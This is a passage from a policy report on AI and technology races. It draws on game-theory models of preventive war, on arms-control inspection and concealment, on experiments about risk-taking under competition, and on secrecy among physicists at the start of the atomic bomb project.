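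In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make disaster less likely when AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than a critical number, and more likely if there are more.

One possible explanation is that speed both helps a firm beat its rivals and makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, they benefit from an earlier arrival, but this benefit shrinks once AGI is coming soon anyway, so they can put more of their extra resources into safety. When there are many firms, an earlier arrival is bad for them, so they hold back a little on speed. They have less reason to do so once AGI is coming soon whatever they do, and they put more of their extra resources into speed.

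Limits on computing power could therefore be counterproductive when only a few firms are racing. The three economists favour having fewer competitors and giving those that remain enough support to invest in safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly may also lead its rivals to slow down, as could a cautious public project.

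These results are not a direct argument against sharing know-how. The comparison in which more firms split a fixed pool of resources fits the break-up of a large company better than the arrival of a new national programme, which would bring its own money and computing power. It is also much harder to reduce the number of competing states than the number of competing firms within one country, where a government can allow mergers or block new entrants.

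### When firms wait for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that may deploy AI systems now or later, and each system might be unsafe. If a firm deploys now, everyone learns whether its system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If it waits, it can run private tests, but these are not fully reliable.

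A firm that deploys early wins a larger share of the market but exposes itself to liability for harm. If two rival firms have similar systems, either can avoid this risk by waiting to see what happens when the other deploys. Each may then hope the other will go first, and both deploy later than would maximise their combined profits.

This similarity can also make competitors rush. Being first matters most if both systems turn out to be safe, because a rival with an unsafe system would have to withdraw and leave the market open. More similar systems are more likely to both be safe, so deploying early becomes more valuable. Choi and colleagues find that this makes premature deployment more likely overall.

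Which effect is stronger depends partly on how dangerous the firms think the technology is. For a given first-mover advantage, they deploy too early when the chance that a system is unsafe is low. As this chance rises, they start waiting for each other, and eventually neither deploys early even if they coordinate. In some cases, a firm deploys early only because it expects its rival to, so both might wait if each were confident that the other would.

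Shared know-how is one reason rivals' systems may be similar. If rivals use the same published methods, each can learn more about its own system from a failure in the other's, but each also has more to gain from deploying first if it expects both systems to work. The benefit of learning from a rival depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does lasting harm. If the first failure could be a disaster for everyone, a firm would not protect itself by waiting for a rival to test the technology.

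## Short-lived leads, concealment and the risk of war

The models discussed so far do not include preventive war. Openness does not always make such a war less likely, because two governments can know each other's strength exactly and still have a reason to fight.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War is costly, so both sides would be better off if they agreed to its eventual outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds two convincing reasons why governments that understand this may still fail to reach a deal. States have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, and they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal.

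To see how private information can cause a war, suppose two states are competing for something worth 1, and fighting would cost each of them 0.2. The leader believes it has an 80% chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 0.6. The laggard has secretly become the stronger side and knows its own chance is 70%, so it won't accept less than 0.5. The two demands add up to 1.1, so no deal can satisfy both. If the leader knew its real chance was only 30%, it would accept as little as 0.1, and many deals would be possible.

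The laggard can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak state would say the same thing to get better terms. Proving its strength may give away too much of its military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had, but Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

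Fearon is cautious about how often hidden strength causes wars. If it often did, a government should lower its estimate of its own chances of winning when a rival refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they often changed their minds about how willing a rival was to fight.

Information about capabilities can help settle disputes of this kind, but it helps much less when the problem is that one side will soon be strong enough to break its promises.

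### A lead that will not last

Suppose the stakes are worth 1 now and 4 later, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. War costs each side 0.2. The leader has a 0.8 chance of winning now, but the laggard is catching up, and that chance will soon fall to 0.5. Both sides know all this. The figures are invented, and the results are calculated for this report.

| Leader's choice | Calculation | Value to the leader |
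|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Keep the peace on the best possible terms | 1 + (4 − 1.8) | 3.2 |

The 1.8 in the second row is what the laggard could get by fighting later, which is half of 4 minus the cost of war. Once it has caught up, it will not settle for less, so the leader does better to fight now, even if the laggard concedes everything in the meantime.

Both sides would still be better off with a deal that gave the leader 4 and the laggard 1 than with war now, which would give the laggard only 0.8. But the laggard would have to promise to take only 1 of the 4 available later, when it could get at least 1.8. The leader has no reason to believe that promise, however well it understands the laggard's intentions.

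Fearon's general version of this problem has the rising side make all the demands, which would reduce the leader's payoff from peace in the example to 2.8. He finds that the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of victory before and after the shift, c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ is how much it values the next period relative to the present one. A patient state has a δ close to 1, so the right-hand side is tiny. It pays for the war once but expects to benefit from victory for a long time.

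In the example, peace becomes possible if the leader's chance of victory falls no lower than 0.65, or if war costs each side at least 0.5. A laggard that expects to overtake by a wide margin might therefore protect itself by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon sees a precedent in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too. In a technology race, the laggard could agree to stop short of parity, but the leader would need to be able to see that it had stopped.

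A longer lead postpones the danger of war. If stakes worth 3 come before the shift and only 2 after it, the leader can get up to 4.2 from peace and has no reason to attack at the start. Just before the shift, though, fighting over the remaining 2 is worth 1.4 to the leader and peace is worth at most 1.2, so it then has a reason to attack.

The declining state in this argument fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and weaken Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep its word after its army had grown. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it produced the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first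 that Russia would back down.

### What disclosure does to a closing lead

Now suppose the laggard knows whether it is about to catch up, but the leader doesn't. If the laggard is not catching up, the leader's chance of victory stays at 0.8.

To keep that weaker laggard from fighting, the leader has to leave it 0.2 of the present stakes. Peace is then worth up to 4.2 to the leader if the laggard is not catching up and 3.0 if it is. War is worth 3.8, so the leader should attack if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the laggard is catching up. The next table shows what happens if the leader's estimate is accurate and the leader can get the best terms the laggard would accept.

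| Chance that the laggard is catching up | Risk of war if this stays secret | Risk of war if the leader finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |

Information about capabilities spares laggards that the leader would otherwise have attacked by mistake, but it also exposes laggards that are about to catch up, which secrecy might have protected. Openness can therefore prevent or cause preventive war, depending on how close the laggard is to catching up.

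A leader that learns it is a year ahead can spend that year on precautions, as in Bostrom's argument about slack, but it can also use the time to attack, sabotage its rival's project or issue an ultimatum. Precautions make more sense if the leader can tolerate being overtaken or expects to stay ahead while it works on them. If it thinks parity would leave it at the rival's mercy, it sees the year as its last chance to prevent that. Disclosing that a laggard is a year behind could therefore make one government more careful and another more aggressive.

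### Hidden arming and mistaken attacks

The table assumes that the laggard will catch up whatever anyone does. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come instead from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

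The earlier example shows why some of these attacks hit a laggard that isn't arming. Suppose the laggard can choose whether to catch up by arming, at a cost of 0.3. If the leader can see it arming in time to attack, the laggard gets 0.5 if it arms and 0.8 if it doesn't, so it doesn't arm. If the leader can't see it and never attacks, the laggard gets 1.7 from arming, so it arms. But a leader that expected the laggard to arm would attack, and a laggard that expected an attack wouldn't arm.

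Neither side can therefore settle on a predictable choice. By this report's own calculation, these invented payoffs lead the laggard to arm one time in three and the leader to attack three times in four. Two of every three attacks hit a laggard that isn't arming. The exact proportions depend on the payoffs, but the leader makes mistakes because it has to decide whether to attack before it knows whether the laggard is arming.

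Observing a rival's choices therefore has a different value from knowing its capabilities. Seeing a choice early enough to respond can deter the rival from making it, whereas discovering a shift that nobody can stop may trigger war. Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to attack. Visible progress would deter a laggard much less if it expected the leader to back down, or if the technology advanced as a by-product of ordinary economic growth.

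In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model one state working on nuclear weapons while another observes its progress imperfectly. Without an agreement, the observing state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Once the weapon exists, no war occurs in the model, because the observing state prefers to offer better terms. The estimated time to completion therefore matters more than the existence of a programme.

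Waiting can be better than attacking immediately. Suppose an attack would cause the watching state 1 unit of harm and a finished weapon would cause it 5. Each year there is a 20% chance that the project will fail on its own, which would make an attack unnecessary. Waiting another year is better as long as the chance of completion in that year is below 5%. Above that, the risk of acting too late outweighs the chance that the project will fail.

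An intelligence report that moved the estimate from 4% to 6% would change the decision, although few agencies could tell those figures apart. In Bas and Coe's model, chance determines both when the programme advances and when the other side finds out. The results include surprise weapons, crises over suspected progress and "mistaken" preventive wars. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that better intelligence, sabotage and other anti-proliferation measures can have counterintuitive effects, and that a policy that discourages one state may encourage another.

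### Why governments hide weakness as well as strength

A state with no secret weapon may still have weaknesses to hide, even though secrecy can provoke an attack on a state that has done nothing. In Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control*, arms races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to bear the strain of higher military spending. A state that admitted it was close to its limit would give its rival a reason to keep building. Kydd's model also supports the common complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

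A state that arms before it negotiates can also benefit from its rival's uncertainty. In the example above, the leader would offer the laggard only the minimum if it knew the laggard had not armed, and would attack if it knew the laggard had started to arm, so the laggard gains by keeping the leader unsure. Coe and Vaynman count Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) among a group of theories in which states arm covertly because their rivals cannot fully observe them, which undermines arms control. In such theories, states create some of the uncertainty themselves, so they would resist efforts to gather better intelligence about them.

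Strong states conceal things too, for the reason Japan did in 1904. A rival that learns about a military advantage can prepare for it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman accept that states fear secret cheating but argue that this fear cannot explain why arms control is so rare, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it. They attribute the rarity to the risk that an inspection good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack.

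In one model of arms control, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. For an agreement to work, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it. But what they learn must not be so useful to the monitoring state that it would rather attack, or start its own build-up, than keep the agreement.

Leaving out the small discount for one period's delay, the first requirement is

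(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect one that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from succeeding compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

In an invented example, λ is 0.1, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. Inspectors then need at least a 17% chance per period of detecting cheating. If success would bring twice the gain, they need at least a 50% chance. Suppose that any inspection with more than a 40% chance of detecting cheating would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. In the first case, an agreement can work with a detection chance between 17% and 40%. In the second, no agreement can work, because any inspection that met the 50% requirement would make an attack worthwhile.

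Coe and Vaynman prove that without this second danger an agreement would always be possible, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Inspection would not need to be perfect. This qualifies Debs and Monteiro's result, since uncertainty about hidden arming leads to war only if the inspected state cannot trust its rival not to exploit what the inspectors see. Fearon's two reasons for war are connected, because states may keep information private when their rivals cannot commit to using it only to verify the agreement.

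Inspection can also raise the benefit of striking first by giving a state an accurate list of targets. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement can hold if attacking instead of defending improves a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, as a share of the stakes. If war would cost each side 20% of the stakes, the limit is 40 percentage points. Inspection could push the advantage past this limit, although Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually add to other causes of war and seldom start one alone.

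The severity of the trade-off depends on what states want to limit and what else is nearby. Plants that produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large and few, and they produce it slowly. Turning that material into a bomb takes less space and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more secrets to rule it out. Technologies with civilian uses are even harder to limit. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states also don't want an agreement to restrict valuable civilian uses.

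### What the cases show

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on the following negotiations.

| Negotiation | What states could see without inspectors | What they feared inspectors would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Enough | Not relevant | Agreement without inspections |
| Land and air forces between the world wars | Too little | Gaps in defences and low stocks | No agreement |
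| US–Soviet arms freeze, 1964 | Too little | Military secrets | No agreement |
| First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) | Enough, thanks to satellites | Not relevant | Agreement without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Too little | Secrets at many weapons sites | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Too little | Much less, under new procedures | Agreement with inspections |
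| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | Too little | How to overthrow the government | No lasting agreement |

In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty warned that inspections could expose dangerously low stocks of war material, and a minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British leaders also worried that if France, an ally, saw how weak Britain was, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States similarly feared that Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines.

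In Iraq, the office that had to hide the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to conceal banned work, but a visit could also reveal how to get past his guards. This was a real danger because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was still hiding something.

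Coe and Vaynman's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that full inspections would have reassured the United States and avoided the 2003 war. They note that investigators searched Iraq thoroughly after the invasion, but those investigators did not need the consent of a government that feared for its survival. The United States wanted to remove that government, so an honest inspection report might not have prevented the war. Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and inspections could have detected the resumption only if they had continued for years.

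The missile talks are better evidence because the rivals and the weapons stayed the same. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept this on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed continuous access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The two sides signed an agreement, accepting that some cheating might go undetected.

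However, the Soviet leadership also changed between the rounds, and the new leaders decided that their generals had objected to inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. So a government's claim that inspection threatens its security may be an excuse, and negotiators' records can't always show whether it is. In later work, Vaynman argues that domestic political change can itself make agreements possible, by giving rivals a reason to hedge or to take a calculated risk. The missile case could support either explanation.

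Coe and Vaynman suggest several ways to ease the trade-off. Better remote sensors can make inspectors unnecessary, as satellites did for missile silos. Open societies should find it easier to make agreements with each other because they have fewer secrets to expose. An outside inspector could report only whether a state is complying, but both sides must trust it to be honest and to keep out spies. Spies infiltrated the UN teams in Iraq. States can also accept imperfect inspection. The nuclear agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that access to those bases might have made the agreement too dangerous for Iran to accept.

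### Showing a capability without losing it

Governments sometimes want to reveal their strength, to deter an enemy or reassure an ally. They can safely display a new tank, which still works after a rival has seen it, but other capabilities stop working once a rival understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this ability secret. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its ability.

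For such capabilities, Green and Long ask whether a state could replace what it reveals and whether the rival could easily respond.

| Example from the 1980s | Could the United States replace it? | Could the Soviet Union easily respond? | American choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy Wing, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military command | Probably not | Yes | Conceal |
| Interception of Soviet air-defence radio | Yes | No, change would be slow and expensive | Reveal |

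In 1983, the United States revealed radio interceptions to show that the Soviet government was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), argue that in long peacetime rivalries, too, the political benefit of revealing a capability can be worth some loss of military advantage. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the rival's ability to counter it is in doubt. This qualifies the view, which they associate with earlier research, that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities.

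A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works, so that its rival learns about the capability but not how to build it. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology was real while feeding it false details. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to defeat stealth. That suggests the secret survived, but it doesn't show that the disclosure deterred anyone. Much of the evidence also comes from intelligence sources that outsiders can't check.

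Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that states need not choose between revealing everything and nothing. He adds that forces may use a weapon badly if complete secrecy means they rarely practise with it. According to Green and Long, so few officials know about the most secret programmes that even participants in classified war games may have to take the programmes' effects on trust. A government can therefore misjudge the balance of power because of its own secrecy as well as its rival's.

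Selective disclosure also gives rivals a distorted view of each other's strength. States can safely show capabilities that are hard to counter, but they hide those that depend on surprise. Two governments that have each revealed a lot may still disagree about who would win a war, because the hidden capabilities could decide it. And a convincing display of new strength can frighten a rival whose own lead is about to end.

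## Experiments on how people behave in a race

In the models in the previous sections, rivals work out their best response to whatever they know about each other. Several experiments have tested whether people do this.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) presented the race to players as a contest between technology companies. The data did not support their main hypotheses, which they had preregistered (published before collecting any data). The finding in the title comes from analyses they decided on later. This makes it weaker evidence, because researchers who look at enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

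### Safe and unsafe development

Volunteers played online in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more for that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only winning or tied players could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

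The table compares what two players would earn on average, calculated from these rules, with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant link.

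The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

People took many risks even when the maximum risk was 90%, possibly because a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize, much as in the race models without luck. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race would have raised a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99, even at the highest risk.

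### Copying a rival and falling behind

The later analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Most clearly, players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient for this pattern in the fullest regression is 0.607 (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, this means a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe instead of 50%.

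The same result means that players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. This gives some support to the idea that rivals may hold back if they can see each other's restraint. But the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is only borderline significant (p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe than others.

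The evidence on falling behind is much less clear. Each step a player was ahead made them less likely to choose Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but this applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. If the regression leaves out players' first-round choices, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

The effect of being behind also depends on what the players have just done. The next table combines the coefficients from the fullest regression to show how the odds of choosing Unsafe change when a player is one step further behind.

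| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so the first row applies to fewer than half of all rounds. In a simpler regression that estimates one effect for all four situations, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this result is also only borderline (0.106, p < 0.1). The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore too strong.

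The effect of position is also hard to measure in this game. The only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often than the rival, so people who like taking risks tend to end up in front. A regression can't fully separate their taste for risk from the effect of being ahead. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would be a better test.

### A private risk in full view

A setback in this experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the race models harms everyone. Players therefore had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness, except that it might help the rival win the prize. People might be more careful if their recklessness could ruin others, or less careful because they would share responsibility for the outcome, as in the models where the loser can also cause a disaster.

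All players could also see their rival's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so the experiment can't show whether they would have behaved differently with less information. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency and monitoring as ways to stop unsafe behaviour from spreading, but they did not test either. Their players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, not governments.

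### Changing what competitors can see

Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, varied what competitors knew. They recruited 400 students at Florida State University and asked them to guess whether most of a set of 15 cards were red or green. Before each guess, a student could turn over between 5 and 15 cards. Turning over more cards made the guess more likely to be right, but each student had only 100 turns per block of guesses. A careful student might make 7 guesses in a block, and a hasty one 20. The score was the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones.

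All students earned a fixed $1.50 a point in the first block. In later blocks, some competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 a point, the bottom scorer $0.50 and the rest $1.50. Some students also learned how many cards the others in their group had turned over on average, what they had scored, or both. In a technology race, the scores roughly correspond to information about rivals' capabilities, and the number of cards to information about how careful rivals are being.

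Competing students who had information about the others checked fewer cards than those who had none. They made 1.30 more guesses in the second block (p = 0.013); the average was about 13. The table shows the results by what students saw.

| What competing students saw | Extra guesses compared with seeing nothing | p |
|---|---|---|
| How many cards others turned over | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Others' scores | 1.09 | 0.127 |
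| Both | 1.73 | 0.005 |

Brookins and colleagues emphasise that only the combined information had a significant effect on competing students. But the three effects do not differ significantly from each other, and twice as many competing students saw both kinds of information as saw either kind alone, so the result does not show that seeing only scores is harmless.

Information had a different effect on students who were not competing. Those who saw only the others' scores or only the others' card counts checked more carefully than those who saw nothing, although the result for scores was borderline. Information about others may therefore encourage risk-taking mainly when people are competing with them.

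This experiment compares private and public information more closely than the AI race experiment does, and it supports the worry that openness can make competitors less careful. But turning over only five cards at a time gives the highest expected score, so a student who checked less was not necessarily making a mistake. A wrong guess also harmed nobody else, and scores reset to zero in each block, so a high scorer in the first block had no head start in the second.

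The experiment is a poor test of how a leader reacts to the size of its lead. Students who learned that they had the top score did not change their behaviour, whereas the race models predict that a leader with a comfortable lead will become more careful. Competing students seemed to take more risks when they were further behind the top score, but the overall effect was not significant (p = 0.118).

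Brookins and colleagues also found no evidence that students imitated each other, which seems to conflict with the copying in the AI race. The results probably differ because a rival's Unsafe move in a two-player race immediately makes the other player more likely to lose. A student who had turned over few cards in one block posed no such threat in the next.

### Other tournaments

In most tournaments it is hard to tell whether a risky choice is a mistake or a sensible gamble. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) avoided this problem by designing a tournament in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Brookins and colleagues report that people in this experiment took more risks when there were more contestants and when they learned what the previous winner had earned. Information about a successful rival can therefore encourage risks that don't improve the chance of winning.

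In an earlier experiment, the same two researchers varied how often people received information about others. When people received it more often, those who were competing took more risks and those who were not took fewer. The card experiment showed a similar pattern with a different task.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Genakos and Pagliero studied professionals competing for large rewards. Competitors just behind the leaders took more risks than the leaders or those far behind. This fits the prediction that a competitor who is behind gambles when they still have a realistic chance of winning and gives up when they don't.

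Competitors near the top of these tournaments, by contrast, performed worse than expected, even though they had more to gain from doing well. In the race models, a leader that sees a close rival may choose to cut precautions, but pressure never causes it to make more errors. If teams of engineers react to pressure as these competitors did, revealing a close race could be dangerous even if nobody deliberately cuts precautions. However, working in a research laboratory is not very similar to competing in public.

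### Effort in patent races

In patent-race experiments, players pay to advance towards an invention, and the first to reach it wins a prize. These games involve no danger, so they show how hard people race but not how people treat safety.

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known model of such races and found only limited support for it. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, as the model predicted, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more later in a race. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers did not drop out as expected when the gap grew.

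*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes a later experiment in which players had complete information and some started ahead. Players made the most effort when tied, less when ahead and the least when behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe had suggested that effort might instead peak when the laggard is about to give up.

The later experiment also included spillovers, in which one player's research benefits the other. Players invested more after receiving a spillover, rather than relaxing and letting their rival do the work. This is some evidence that shared know-how can speed up a race. The experiment didn't test whether spillovers also make players more reckless, because it included no precautions for them to abandon.

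### Bargaining before a shift in power

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested Fearon's two explanations of why states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off. Volunteers played national leaders dividing a prize of 10 points, each worth 50 cents. According to the paper's supplement, the game had two stages, and a war cost each side 2 points.

| When war starts | Rising side gets | Declining side gets |
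|---|---|---|
| First stage, with equal strength | 3 | 3 |
| Second stage, after power shifts | 5 | 1 |

The rising side made a demand in the first stage. In some rounds the computer held it to that demand, and in others the rising side could ask for more once it had become stronger. In the second kind of round, the declining side could expect to end up with only about 1 point, so it did better to fight at once and get 3. A leader whose lead will not last faces the same problem.

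Quek found that conflict was much more common when the rising side could change its demand. Telling the players each other's costs of war made no significant difference when power was about to shift. This supports the argument that openness cannot prevent a war if the problem is that one side can't be trusted to keep a deal.

Quek's players always knew how strong each side was and when the balance would change. Only the cost of war was hidden, so the experiment did not test what happens when the leading side is unsure whether its rival is catching up. The theory also predicted that players would fight whether or not they knew each other's costs, as long as the rising side could change its demand. Quek argues in the supplement that the small stakes may understate the problem, since people might be even less trusting if lives depended on the outcome. That is plausible, but higher stakes might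 also make a government try harder to avoid a war than a student would to avoid losing a dollar.

### Predictions with and without a test

Some of the models' main predictions still have little or no support from these experiments.

| Prediction | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Information about rivals can make competitors take more risks | Some support, but from tasks where carelessness harmed nobody else |
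| Disclosure calms a lopsided race and tightens a close one | No direct test |
| Capable laggards gamble and distant ones give up | Consistent with professional tournaments |
| Luck makes close rivals more careful | No direct test |
| Rivals stop if they can see each other stop soon enough | Players tended to match Safe moves, but always saw them immediately |
| Shared know-how makes a race more dangerous | More effort in a patent race, but no test of safety |
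| A coming shift in power can cause war without hidden information | Good support in a bargaining game |

The missing tests would not be hard to design. Experimenters could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's race so that a setback wiped out both players' earnings and one player had a head start of random size. Players in some pairs would see each other's positions and players in others would not, which would show whether disclosure has opposite effects in close and lopsided races. In a second version, players could stop, and experimenters could delay the news by one, two or five rounds. That would test Fudenberg and Koh's result that somewhat faster news can sometimes make restraint harder.

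## The atomic bomb: fear of an unseen rival and the spread of its secrets

During the race for the atomic bomb, the rivals' knowledge of each other's work changed several times. Until 1940, physicists published most of their know-how. During the war, the United States and Germany knew little about each other's projects. After August 1945, everyone knew that a bomb was possible, but only the Americans, the British and, thanks to its spies, the Soviet Union knew in any detail how to build one.

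### Physicists try to keep a secret

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wanted to keep Germany from learning whether the splits released more neutrons. In February 1939, as he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris suggesting that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter only in private.

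Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Szilard's colleague Enrico Fermi first answered the idea with "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority. That spring, Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals but that the journals delay printing them. Their authors would still get credit for being first, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Joliot's group, which had just published evidence that fission releases neutrons, did not.

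The French had several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and his group doubted that everyone would comply. If others published first, the group could lose credit and the money it needed for work on nuclear power. It also doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, gives as another reason that an American journal, the *Physical Review*, had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

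Szilard thought that if the Americans withheld their results while reading Joliot's, Joliot would be at a disadvantage and would have to withhold his too. Fermi saw no point in hiding what the French had already printed. Publication continued for about another year, until the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940. The table, based on Weart's list, shows what was public by then.

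| Discovery | Date | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Yes |
| Each split releases two or three neutrons | March 1939 | Yes |
| The rare isotope uranium-235 is the part that splits | March 1939 | Yes |
| A reactor will work with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons | June 1939 to February 1940 | No, but American, French, German and Soviet groups each worked it out |
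| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | No |
| Reactors can make plutonium, another bomb material | Spring 1940 | No |
| It is possible to isolate enough uranium-235 for a bomb | Spring 1940 | No |

The basic physics was therefore available to everyone. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) urged the Soviet military to work on atomic energy and cited recent research, most of it published abroad.

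The withheld result on carbon may have mattered most. Fermi's group found that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work in a reactor. In Germany, a measurement by Walther Bothe suggested that it would not, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. If the Americans had published their figure, the Germans might have corrected the mistake, but they would still have lacked the factories they needed.

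The lack of published research on fission also hinted at the American programme. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that nobody abroad was publishing on fission or citing his discovery. He concluded that the Americans must have a nuclear programme. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* adds that he wrote to Stalin about the missing papers in April 1942. German scientists could have noticed the same gap, but apparently drew no conclusion from it during the war.

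### Two wrong guesses about a rival

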